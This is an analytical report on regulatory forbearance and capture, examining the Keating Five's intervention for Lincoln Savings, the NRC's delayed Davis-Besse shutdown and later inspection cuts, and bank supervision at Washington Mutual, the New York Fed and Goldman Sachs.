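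The senators' best argument was that the examination had taken too long. Glenn said that ordinary examinations took up to six months, and this one was still open after a year. Lincoln's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Young, had accused the examiners of near-harassment in a letter. The accountant who wrote it later went to work for Keating. The supervisors replied that Lincoln's investments were unusually complex and that Lincoln had caused some of the delay itself. It had once told examiners to request documents through its lawyers in New York. In March it had answered their criticisms of its assets with a stack of paper about two feet high, and they had read every page.

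The supervisors then told the senators that none of the 52 loan files they had checked contained a credit report on the borrower. They said someone had put undated papers into the files, sometimes more than a year after an investment, to make it look as if Lincoln had studied it beforehand. Lincoln had also kept a $12 million profit on its books from a sale that the buyer had cancelled. Michael Patriarca, who ran supervision at the San Francisco bank, said they were asking the Justice Department to consider criminal charges. DeConcini replied that this surprised him, and that the senators had thought they were helping a viable company against excessive regulation.

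McCain ended his dealings with Keating after this meeting. Cranston and DeConcini continued to help Keating until regulators seized Lincoln two years later. In January 1988, Glenn arranged a lunch for Keating with Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House.

### A new chairman and a friendlier supervisor

By 1 May the San Francisco supervisors had decided that they needed to take control of Lincoln, and they recommended that the Board seize it or at least issue a cease-and-desist order. Gray's term ended on 30 June, and he left the decision to his successor because his quarrel with Keating would make any action look vindictive. The campaign against him had therefore kept him from acting, although it had not shown that the examiners were wrong about anything. The Board's legal power was also in doubt. Black writes that its authority to take over a state-chartered thrift such as Lincoln had expired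 and the bill to restore it was still before Congress.

The new chairman was Danny Wall, a former aide to Senator Jake Garn. Cranston called him that summer to urge a prompt decision. In early September Wall postponed a visit to Lincoln by the regional supervisors and agreed to consider the case in Washington. On 24 September he met Keating without the San Francisco staff and heard the company's objections. Wall later said, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), that he had not yet read the staff's recommendation against Lincoln and that Keating's visit brought it to his attention.

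Wall rejected the recommendation. In the spring of 1988 the Board took Lincoln away from the San Francisco office and signed a "memorandum of understanding" that let Keating continue to run the thrift. The Los Angeles Times' *Seidman Says Wall Erred by Meeting With Lincoln Chief* reported that Seidman had warned Wall in 1987 that moving the case to Washington would set a "very, very bad precedent". Lincoln got a new supervisor by complaining, and other thrifts could try the same.

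The Board then examined Lincoln itself. Its July 1988 report put Lincoln's problem assets at $800 million, up from $47 million in the 1986 report and more than four times Lincoln's capital. The Board still waited nine months to act. Meanwhile American Continental sold its own uninsured bonds to Lincoln's customers, many of whom had come to a branch to buy insured deposits.

Wall's view of Keating changed only when California's savings and loan commissioner reported that American Continental was collecting money from Lincoln for taxes and keeping it. As late as 5 April 1989, according to a board member's notes, Wall thought Keating might find a buyer. American Continental filed for bankruptcy on 13 April, and the Board seized Lincoln the next day. The FDIC found it insolvent by about $800 million and expected an eventual loss of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Events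 in the Keating Five Case* later put the cost at $2.6 billion.

### The Speaker's bill and the president's budget office

Unlike the five senators, Jim Wright of Texas could hold up the Board's money. In 1986 he was House majority leader, and the Board badly needed a bill to refinance the FSLIC, its insolvent insurance fund. In September a Dallas property investor, Craig Hall, visited Wright to complain about how the Board had treated him. Wright took the bill off the House calendar. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that he put it back only after Gray had assured him that supervisors would cooperate with ailing Texas thrifts.

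The House passed the bill in October, so the hold lasted only weeks. Gray's assurance probably mattered more, because it meant the Board would not enforce its own rules against certain thrifts. The bill still did not become law. Black writes that Cranston helped kill it in the Senate at Keating's request, whereas Romer and Weingast blame a dispute between the two chambers over housing programmes and banking rules.

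When the bill returned in 1987, Wright, by then Speaker, told committee members in effect that there would be no bill without forbearance. In late April he switched to supporting the full $15 billion the Board wanted, while keeping the forbearance provisions, but the House rejected the larger sum 258 to 153. The industry's main lobby had opposed it. Healthy thrifts would have had to pay for much of the refinancing, and weak ones did not want the FSLIC to be able to afford to close them. The law Congress passed in August provided less than three-quarters of what the Board wanted and let thrifts in depressed regions stay open with capital of only 0.5 percent of assets, instead of 3 percent.

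Wright acknowledged contacting supervisors for thrift owners but denied any undue influence. Vernon Savings of Dallas, one of the thrifts for which he had sought leniency, cost about $1 billion when it failed. Romer and Weingast consider his behaviour, and that of Congress generally, ordinary politics. Legislators help people who ask for help and can return the favour, and in 1986 hardly any taxpayers knew they would have to pay for the thrifts. Their argument explains Congress persuasively, but the executive branch had already weakened supervision by then.

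The Bank Board had asked for a much larger examination budget for 1985, and the president's Office of Management and Budget had refused. Between 1982 and 1984 the number of examiners and supervisors fell from 1,379 to 1,337, while the industry's assets grew from $686 billion to $978 billion. Assets per official rose from about $500 million to $730 million. The FDIC attributes the refusal to the administration's wish for a smaller government. The refusal did not save taxpayers money, because thrifts paid for their own supervision.

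In 1985 the Board got around this limit by moving its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks, whose budgets the president's office did not control. A year later the staff numbered 2,986, more than double its 1984 level. The shortage probably helped Lincoln at first, because Lincoln bought its land in Colorado and Texas in late 1984 and 1985, when there were few examiners per thrift. But in 1986 the San Francisco bank was able to keep examiners at Lincoln for eight months, so understaffing does not explain why the Board waited after that.

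### Serving a constituent or interfering with a supervisor

The Senate Ethics Committee investigated all five senators and announced its findings in February 1991. The Los Angeles Times reported them in *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991).

| Senator | What the committee concluded |
|---|---|
| Alan Cranston | He engaged in "an impermissible pattern of conduct" that linked fund-raising with official acts. The committee reprimanded him in November 1991. |
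| Dennis DeConcini | He broke no rule, but his aggressive intervention was inappropriate and gave the appearance of impropriety. |
| Donald Riegle | He broke no rule, but his conduct gave the appearance of impropriety and showed poor judgement. |
| John Glenn | He showed poor judgement in arranging a meeting between Keating and Wright after learning of the criminal investigation. |
| John McCain | He showed poor judgement. The committee had no jurisdiction over flights he had taken on Keating's plane as a member of the House. |

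Cranston had solicited $994,000 from Keating, of which $850,000 went to voter registration groups Cranston supported. The Los Angeles Times' *Memos Describe Cranston, Keating Fund-Raising Ties* describes the events of late 1987. In September, Cranston's fund-raiser sent him a story about Wall that was good news for Keating and suggested that he ask Keating for $250,000. In November, Keating's lobbyist delivered cheques for that amount to Cranston's office, and six days later Cranston called Wall to discuss the friction between Lincoln and the San Francisco supervisors. The lobbyist, who testified under immunity, denied any bargain, and the committee did not find one.

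The senators said in their defence that they had been serving a constituent, and the committee largely accepted this as a reason to intervene. The Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991) show that it found nothing improper in what Cranston did for Lincoln apart from the link to Keating's money. Lincoln employed hundreds of Californians, and Cranston had seen two documents that gave him reason to worry about how it was being treated, a letter from Arthur Young and a report by Greenspan. But Keating's side had paid both authors. Legislators who hear from the company first will often have documents like these, and supervisors can't easily rebut them because their own findings are confidential.

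Cranston told the Senate that no established norm forbade what he had done, and asked how a senator could refuse legitimate help to people because they had once given money. Warren Rudman, a member of the committee, called his argument "poppycock" and said that other senators kept fund-raising separate from their official work. The committee conceded that no written standard existed.

In 1992, the Senate adopted a rule on how senators may intervene with government agencies. Under Rule 43 of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, senators may ask an agency for information, urge it to decide promptly, express an opinion and ask it to reconsider. They may not choose whom to help on the basis of contributions. The rule addresses corruption better than it protects supervisors, because pressure from a senator who has received nothing can have the same effect. DeConcini's request for forbearance might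 even count as expressing an opinion, which the rule permits. A better rule would let senators ask when an examination will end but not propose terms for its outcome, because only the first leaves the decision to the supervisor.

### How much of the delay the senators caused

The Ethics Committee did not try to determine the meetings' effect on the Bank Board, and Rudman told the Senate that this effect was irrelevant to its case. The meetings plainly did not frighten the San Francisco supervisors, who within a month recommended seizing Lincoln. Gray also refused the bargain. He probably left the decision to Wall partly for political reasons, since he feared looking vindictive and still needed votes for the refinancing bill. But Wall had no feud with Keating, and he no longer needed votes for the bill once it became law in August 1987.

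Wall denied that politics had influenced him. He told Congress that "we did not have a solid case" in late 1987 because Lincoln appeared solvent and well capitalised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Trust Keating' Policy Assailed by House Panel* (1989). That may have justified not seizing Lincoln, but it did not justify rejecting a cease-and-desist order, which the Board could issue against a solvent thrift for breaking its rules. A more innocent explanation is that the Board had long had few enforcement lawyers and preferred voluntary agreements to cases it might lose, but this doesn't explain why it took Lincoln away from the office that wanted to act.

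Wall and his assistants also seem to have trusted Keating. According to a board member's notes, Wall said in May 1988 that Keating was "no Don Dixon", a reference to the owner of Vernon Savings. The official whom Wall had put in charge of the case testified that he sensed the board members wanted to settle it "on a friendly basis". Black attributes this to a January 1988 meeting, arranged by Cranston, at which Keating told Wall he had just seen the Speaker. Black had lost the case to Washington, which gave him reason to blame politics, and Wall had reason to deny it. Romer and Weingast point out that agencies learn what Congress wants without orders, so the lack of an explicit demand does not clear the senators.

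Still, Gray and the San Francisco staff faced the same senators and did not give in. From July 1988 Wall also had his own agency's examination, which he could not dismiss as the work of hostile regional staff. The senators and Wright gave Keating access and time, and they probably caused much of the delay up to August 1987. Wall and his staff bear most of the responsibility for the delay over the next 20 months.

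By one estimate, Lincoln lost another $2 billion after May 1987, nearly the whole cost of the failure. That is probably too high, because Lincoln had bought much of its worst land by then. The harm to the people who bought American Continental's bonds is easier to trace to the delay. After San Francisco's recommendation, the company sold nearly $200 million of these bonds, mainly to Lincoln's customers, and they became worthless.

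## Davis-Besse: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission delays a shutdown, 2001–2002

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. In November 2001 senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could look for cracks. Less than two weeks later, without any senator intervening, they dropped the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. When workers finally inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple almost through its lid. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money. The commissioners who head the agency unanimously denied this.

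### How acid ate into the reactor head

In a reactor like Davis-Besse's, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel inside a steel vessel. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the vessel, called the reactor head, is carbon steel more than six inches thick. The acid can corrode carbon steel, so the inside of the head is lined with a thin layer of stainless steel. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and most of them hold the rods that slow or stop the reaction.

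Several nozzles had cracked lengthwise, and acidic water leaked through the cracks onto the unlined outside of the head. Engineers expected such water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals that do little harm. But the experts consulted for GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) said that some of the acid can stay wet under the crystals and get stronger as the water evaporates. A 1987 industry study concluded that concentrated acid could eat up to four inches of steel a year. The leak that did most of the damage was probably only 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day, but it continued for years.

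On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped over because the steel around it was gone. The NRC's inspection team (2002) measured a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide that went through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only the lining, at most 0.38 inches thick, remained. It was not designed to hold pressure and had bulged by about an eighth of an inch.

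If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. Emergency pumps would have had to replace the water, and if they had failed, the fuel would probably have melted and released radioactive material. The advocacy group Public Citizen pointed to a 2003 NRC finding that the plant's emergency cooling system had serious defects and might not have worked properly. In 2004, the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months if the reactor had not been shut down, but called the estimate very uncertain.

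### What the resident inspectors saw

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. It normally limits them to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the company. The two inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to several signs of a leak.

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of reactor water | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999 |
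| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Replaced monthly | Clogged hundreds of times by 2002, some with rust |

The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, so the leak did not worry its inspectors. In their 1999 reports, they called the acid and rust a "distraction to plant personnel".

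A FirstEnergy official said that during the spring 2000 refuelling shutdown he had shown one of the NRC's resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor head. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember this but had no reason to doubt the official. He said the pictures would not have worried him, because he didn't know what the rust and acid might mean and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, although it recorded the work as complete. The NRC's lessons-learned task force (2002) reported more firmly that the senior resident inspector had learned of the deposits at the time but had not told his supervisor or followed up.

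Other people at the NRC knew more about the danger. In 1993 the agency had considered whether leaking nozzles could badly corrode a reactor head, and had accepted the industry's view that someone would notice the leak first. France took nozzle cracks more seriously and required extensive inspections, which led plants there to replace their reactor heads. The NRC regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's check of the head in 2000 had not heard of the agency's letters about boric acid, and his branch chief did not know about the clogged filters. The regional office was short of staff and preoccupied with plants it considered worse.

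The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so Davis-Besse got fewer inspections. Under a rating system that began in April 2000, the plant received only green, the best rating. The new system also excluded minor issues from inspection reports, so leaks below the limit, which counted as minor, no longer appeared in them.

Most of this looks like error and understaffing. Neither GAO nor the task force blamed the resident inspectors' failure on favouritism toward FirstEnergy, and the inspectors evidently did not understand what they were seeing. The good rating is more troubling, because a plant with a good record got fewer inspections, which left fewer chances to find problems that would damage that record.

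### From the bulletin to the compromise

In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its reactor nozzles. These are more dangerous than cracks running along the nozzles because, if one goes all the way round, the pressure can eject the nozzle from the reactor head. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this general type. It asked the owners of the 12 reactors at greatest risk to shut down and inspect the nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait. The date had no scientific basis; NRC staff chose it to give owners five months to plan.

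By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed plan. D.C. Cook, in Michigan, had won a delay to 19 January because it had already stood idle for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March, and based its case partly on its earlier inspections of the head. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by the anti-nuclear group NIRS that quotes internal NRC emails, points out that the inspection in 2000 had covered only 65 percent of the nozzles. The rest were hidden by boric acid, which FirstEnergy said came from other leaks. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

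Even without knowing this, the NRC had good reason to expect cracks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence prohibited any leak through the reactor head. On 16 November Samuel Collins, director of the NRC's reactor office, sent his superior a draft shutdown order. He wrote that the NRC could not assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the order went to the commissioners on 21 November.

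About six days later Collins had a senior manager call FirstEnergy's president to explain the status of the order and ask what the company could do to make it unnecessary. In a list sent that afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest it could get new fuel. It would also run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler to slow the cracking, postpone maintenance on emergency equipment so that it stayed available, and assign a "dedicated operator" to the emergency water supply.

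Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer, and they voted twice. In the first vote, three people preferred the order to the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle would blow out, or something else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern prevented the NRC from accepting the offer. The three dissenters told Collins that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he accepted the offer on 29 November.

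Two of FirstEnergy's concessions were worth little. An NRC engineer had calculated that the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth by less than two degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference. In December the resident inspectors found that the "dedicated operator" would be a worker without an operator's licence who also had other duties. An NRC risk analyst could not see how this would make the plant significantly safer. The residents had done their job well, but the NRC had already accepted the deal and kept to it.

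### The Inspector General and the commissioners

The NRC's own Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy.

NRC staff had told investigators openly that they considered cost. One of the agency's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", and Collins said it was right to consider a company's finances as long as the plant stayed safe. An internal memo showed that FirstEnergy's president had discussed the impact of an early shutdown with Collins. Another manager had written in an email that it would "clearly be punitive" to shut plants immediately if they then had to wait a month for inspection equipment.

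Bell also found that the staff wanted absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, although the law lets the NRC act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" of safety. One senior official said the agency tried to prepare cases that it was guaranteed to win in court. At Davis-Besse the NRC probably would not have had to go to court, because FirstEnergy's president had told Collins that if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, the plant would shut down before the end of the year without an order, and that a phone call would be enough. Collins confirmed this. He also said he had never been ready to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it, a doubt that nobody else expressed to the investigators.

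The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all the commissioners on 8 January 2003. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he accepted part of one of Bell's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had put safety first, because they considered cost only after agreeing unanimously that the plant could run safely until February. The bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and the commissioners had no doubt that the NRC would have issued it in that case.

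Meserve also pointed out that the staff had been right about the cracks. FirstEnergy found cracks in five nozzles, but only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. Nobody had known about the corrosion, and he called judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking." But he conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier. They did so only in December 2002, a year after the decision.

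### The missing guidance and the risk estimate

GAO found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. For Davis-Besse, NRC staff borrowed the guidance for changes to a plant's licence, which sets out five safety principles. In September 2001 they thought the plant failed four of the five, including the one that allows only a small increase in the risk of core damage. The day after Collins accepted the offer, they told the commissioners' assistants that the plant still did not clearly meet four of the five.

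To estimate the added risk, the NRC multiplied the chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water, 1 in 50, by the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

Under the guidance, the NRC would generally reject any change that raised the yearly probability of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more. The estimated increase was more than five times this limit and would roughly double the plant's existing risk. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. They put the added probability for that period at 1 in 200,000, though scaling the yearly estimate to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. Both figures are well above the limit of 1 in 2 million that the NRC used when plants asked to relax their operating rules.

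The estimate was also unreliable. It left out corrosion, and the NRC had not calculated its uncertainty. GAO's experts thought the uncertainty was probably large enough to make the estimate's usefulness questionable. In the slides for the commissioners' assistants, which NIRS reprinted, the added risk ranged from 0.0000011 to 0.00013 a year, a more than hundredfold difference. Some officials told GAO they had relied on the estimate, while another had ignored it.

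These figures also help explain how the staff could vote unanimously to accept a risk that exceeded the NRC's limits. If a nozzle failure had a 1 in 50 chance of happening in a year, it had about a 1 in 400 chance of happening in those seven weeks. That chance was small, but still higher than the NRC's guidance allowed.

### Which account the record supports

The commissioners are right that the staff did not know about the corrosion, and the bulletin did allow owners to argue for a later inspection date. An inspection at the end of December would have found nearly the same hole, because acid had been corroding the steel for at least four years. The signs the NRC missed between 1998 and 2001 therefore mattered more than the seven-week delay.

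The record supports Bell on cost. The main change between 16 and 29 November was FirstEnergy's offer, and its safety measures were weak. The compromise date depended on when FirstEnergy could get fuel. In his reply, Meserve relied on the unanimous second vote without mentioning that the first had split. The draft order would have required FirstEnergy to show that its nozzles were sound, whereas the second vote was only on whether the staff expected one to fail within seven weeks, which was a much easier test for the company to pass.

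Still, "in large part" slightly overstates Bell's evidence. The staff may have sincerely thought the plant was safe and seen cost as a reason to be flexible. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about cost, and could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. No minutes exist of the meeting where the staff voted, so nobody can tell whether they would have accepted the same risk if the delay had not saved FirstEnergy money.

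The decision was forbearance, and probably the harmful kind, since the risk exceeded the NRC's limits even by the agency's own flawed estimate. The evidence for capture is weaker. Bell reported no jobs or favours, and the NRC's concern for owners' costs was a public goal that applied to every plant. The staff wanted to be certain of winning in court, which looks more like self-protection than capture. But FirstEnergy got better terms by holding out. According to NIRS, another company, Dominion, shut two reactors for inspection after the NRC threatened an order.

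### What the NRC changed, and its cuts to inspection in 2025 and 2026

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC required closer examinations of reactor heads at all similar plants and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. By March 2004 it had carried out 21 of the task force's 51 recommendations. It rejected GAO's advice to write guidance on shutdowns, saying it already had enough. That claim is hard to accept, because the lack of a clear standard had let the staff replace a strict test with a lenient one. The NRC also declined to develop a way of spotting early decline in a company's attention to safety, because it thought doing so would come too close to managing the plants.

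Since 2025 the NRC has been cutting inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to find ways to improve its inspection programmes, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". That July inspectors began checking only the minimum number of items each procedure allows. The commissioners approved further changes in March 2026, and the NRC (2026) put the total reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 percent. This would reduce inspections at a typical two-reactor site from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

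*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) presents the staff's case for the cuts. Since 2000, the number of events a year that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. This is fairly good evidence that plants have become safer, because neither measure depends much on how hard inspectors look. The staff also cite a 70 percent fall in the more serious inspection findings, which is less convincing because Davis-Besse had no such findings under the new rating system until workers discovered the hole.

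Every plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, but the NRC has dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). King expected the changes to free 232 hours of the residents' time. They will spend some of it inspecting engineering, security and emergency planning, which regional specialists used to do, and will also help with extra inspections when a plant needs them.

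Specialists will spend less time inspecting each plant. Engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The staff proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners instructed them to plan a 175-hour inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year. The NRC will therefore depend more on the two resident inspectors who work at the plant every day, with fewer visits from outsiders who could notice what the residents have missed. At Davis-Besse, the residents saw the signs but lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret them. The commissioners have ordered training for the residents' new tasks, and how well the residents do them will depend largely on the quality of that training.

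Two other changes recall Davis-Besse more directly. The NRC has changed its test for which problems count as more than minor, so inspectors will record fewer low-level findings. That change drew a formal objection from within the agency's staff. The staff also proposed spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion. Companies must still fix the problems that inspectors find, but a small leak may again be left out of the reports that officials elsewhere in the agency read.

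According to Power Magazine, the NRC is also reorganising to combine licensing and inspection within each of three divisions, which will cover new reactors, operating reactors and nuclear materials. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026) reports that the agency will also create an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. Closer contact with licensing engineers could give resident inspectors the technical knowledge that did not reach them at Davis-Besse. But the reorganisation is also meant to speed up licensing, and managers under pressure to approve projects quickly may not welcome bad news from inspectors.

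## Examiners stationed inside large banks, 2004–2014

Large American banks get much more attention from supervisors than Davis-Besse got from its two resident inspectors, who saw signs of a leak but did not know what they meant. In 2014 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) had the equivalent of about 20 people, many of them specialists, working on each of the largest financial companies it supervised. But supervisors can be lenient even when they have enough people and knowledge. At Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, examiners reported serious weaknesses for years while their agency declined to force the bank to fix them. At Goldman Sachs, an examiner named Carmen Segarra secretly recorded her colleagues' discussions, and lost her job after refusing to soften a finding.

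### A year in the work of a supervisory team

The New York Fed, one of twelve regional banks in the Federal Reserve System, supervises banks on behalf of the Board of Governors in Washington. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the New York Fed's teams work but does not assess how well that work succeeds. Its authors were all New York Fed staff.

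A senior officer heads each team and deals directly with the bank's chief executive and board. Some team members follow the bank's profits and capital, and others follow a line of business or the way the bank manages itself. Risk specialists cover subjects such as lending, trading and legal compliance.

The team starts each year with a list of the bank's main risks and uses it to draw up a plan, which it doesn't show the bank. It spends most of its time reading the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily, and meeting the bank's managers. Examiners often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. If something worries them, they look more closely, either informally or through a formal examination, which takes longer. In 2014, routine monitoring and miscellaneous work took about 60 percent of the teams' time, and formal examinations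 of a single bank took 13 percent. Each year the team also proposes a rating for the bank, from 1 (best) to 5, which a committee of Federal Reserve officials must approve.

When a team discovers a weakness, it usually issues a supervisory finding, which the Federal Reserve calls a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The table covers the largest companies the New York Fed supervised from January 2011 to November 2014, with numbers rounded to the nearest ten.

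| Action | Issued | Closed (average time taken) | Still open (average age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 680 (1.4 years) | 660 (1.7 years) |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 110 (1.0 year) | 50 (1.8 years) |
| Confidential agreement with the bank | 20 | – | 20 (2.3 years) |
| Formal enforcement action | 20 | 10 (0.5 years) | 10 (2.7 years) |

Findings, which are not public, made up about 97 percent of the total. Even the "immediate" ones took a year to close on average. Slow repairs don't prove that supervisors were lenient, since a bank may have to rebuild its computer systems or retrain thousands of staff. But for less serious findings, the team that meets the bank's managers every week may also decide whether the bank has done enough, and outsiders cannot check its judgement.

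Until shortly before 2014, the New York Fed's examination teams had their offices inside the banks and spent roughly 90 percent of their hours there. That share fell to about 55 percent in 2014, as the New York Fed began moving the teams back to its own building, partly to protect their independence.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had more than $300 billion of assets and 43,000 employees. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress had set up in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. The FDIC insured WaMu's $188 billion of deposits and could examine it too. WaMu's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

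A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examiners found significant problems every year from 2004 to 2008 in how Washington Mutual (WaMu) made loans, valued homes, managed risk and packaged its mortgages into securities. The examiners asked for corrections, which WaMu promised but failed to make. The OTS took no enforcement action to hold WaMu to its promises until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The agency also resisted, and at times obstructed, attempts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to examine WaMu.

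The OTS therefore had the facts and the power to issue binding orders. One likely reason for its restraint is that it was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. WaMu, the largest of them, provided well over a tenth of the agency's revenue. A thrift that disliked the OTS could switch to another regulator.

WaMu's fees probably don't fully explain the Office of Thrift Supervision's leniency. According to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, Senate investigators found that the agency had long promoted the interests of thrifts in general, most of which paid it much less. It might have feared losing the industry, or its officials might have shared the industry's optimism. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reports that one examiner's colleagues mocked him as "the housing 'bubble'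 boy" for his gloomy forecasts. Another examiner complained that people who criticised subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit) were called "chicken little". Ridicule like this can silence examiners without any pressure from the bank. But the optimism behind it may not have come from contact with bankers, since millions of Americans without such contact also believed that house prices would keep rising.

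The FDIC is a useful comparison because it had no fees from WaMu's charter at stake and wanted to examine the bank more closely. But its insurance fund might have to pay depositors if WaMu failed, which gave it a stronger reason to worry than the OTS had, so its wish to examine the bank does not prove that the OTS was captured. The OTS's resistance is stronger evidence, since a supervisor that sincerely believed the bank was sound had little to lose from a second opinion except its pride and its control of the case.

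### What David Beim heard at the New York Fed in 2009

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked through the summer with eight senior officials and interviewed dozens of staff. Everyone involved expected his report to stay secret, but a commission investigating the crisis later published it.

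Staff told Beim that they were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that layers of internal review weakened their findings. Specialists who visited banks to examine particular risks complained that the "relationship" examiners permanently stationed there controlled access to the bank and were too deferential to its managers. Before the crisis, officials had sat through long presentations on growing dangers in the financial system, but none of these meetings ended with a decision to act. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to ProPublica, senior officials asked Beim to remove this remark, and he refused.

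Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told the Senate that he had found no evidence of the New York Fed putting banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found a great deal of what he called the "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator is too timid to enforce its rules. The distinction matters more for judging officials' motives than for the public, since habitual timidity favours the banks whatever the officials intend.

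Beim offered several explanations for the timidity. Officials who want promotion tend to agree with their superiors, and in his view all bright mid-career regulators hope for a job at a company they regulate. Regulators also depend on bankers to explain what the banks are doing. In about 1980, when Beim worked at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked him to teach its staff about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After several hours, the staff still had only an elementary understanding. A bank must hand over any documents its supervisor requests, but examiners cannot easily compel a banker to explain them well, so they try to stay on good terms.

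Beim's evidence is stronger for the existence of deference than for its causes. Many staff described the deference to him, although they did so just after a crisis, when it was tempting to blame the bosses. His point about jobs is a guess about people's private hopes.

### Goldman Sachs's deal with Santander

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, partly on Beim's advice, and began stationing risk specialists permanently inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in compliance, joined that October and went to Goldman Sachs. Michael Silva, one of the eight officials who had worked with Beim, headed the team there. Worried by what she saw, Segarra bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. The recordings are rare evidence of how supervisors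 talk in private, though Segarra chose what to record and the journalists chose what to use.

On Friday 6 January 2012, Goldman told the team about a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank under pressure to show that it had enough capital. Santander would transfer some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would reduce the capital Santander needed. Goldman would return the shares after a few years and, according to Silva, earn a $40 million fee. The deal closed that Sunday. Silva called it "legal but shady" because he thought its purpose was to make Santander look stronger than it was.

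Silva wanted to press Goldman, but the New York Fed's general counsel warned him not to claim powers the New York Fed didn't have. Segarra then found a clause in the contract that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was there for Goldman's own benefit, and the supervisors dropped the subject. Segarra also suggested that Goldman might have skipped required money-laundering checks, but her colleagues ignored her. They discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring anything. The recordings do not show whether they sent it.

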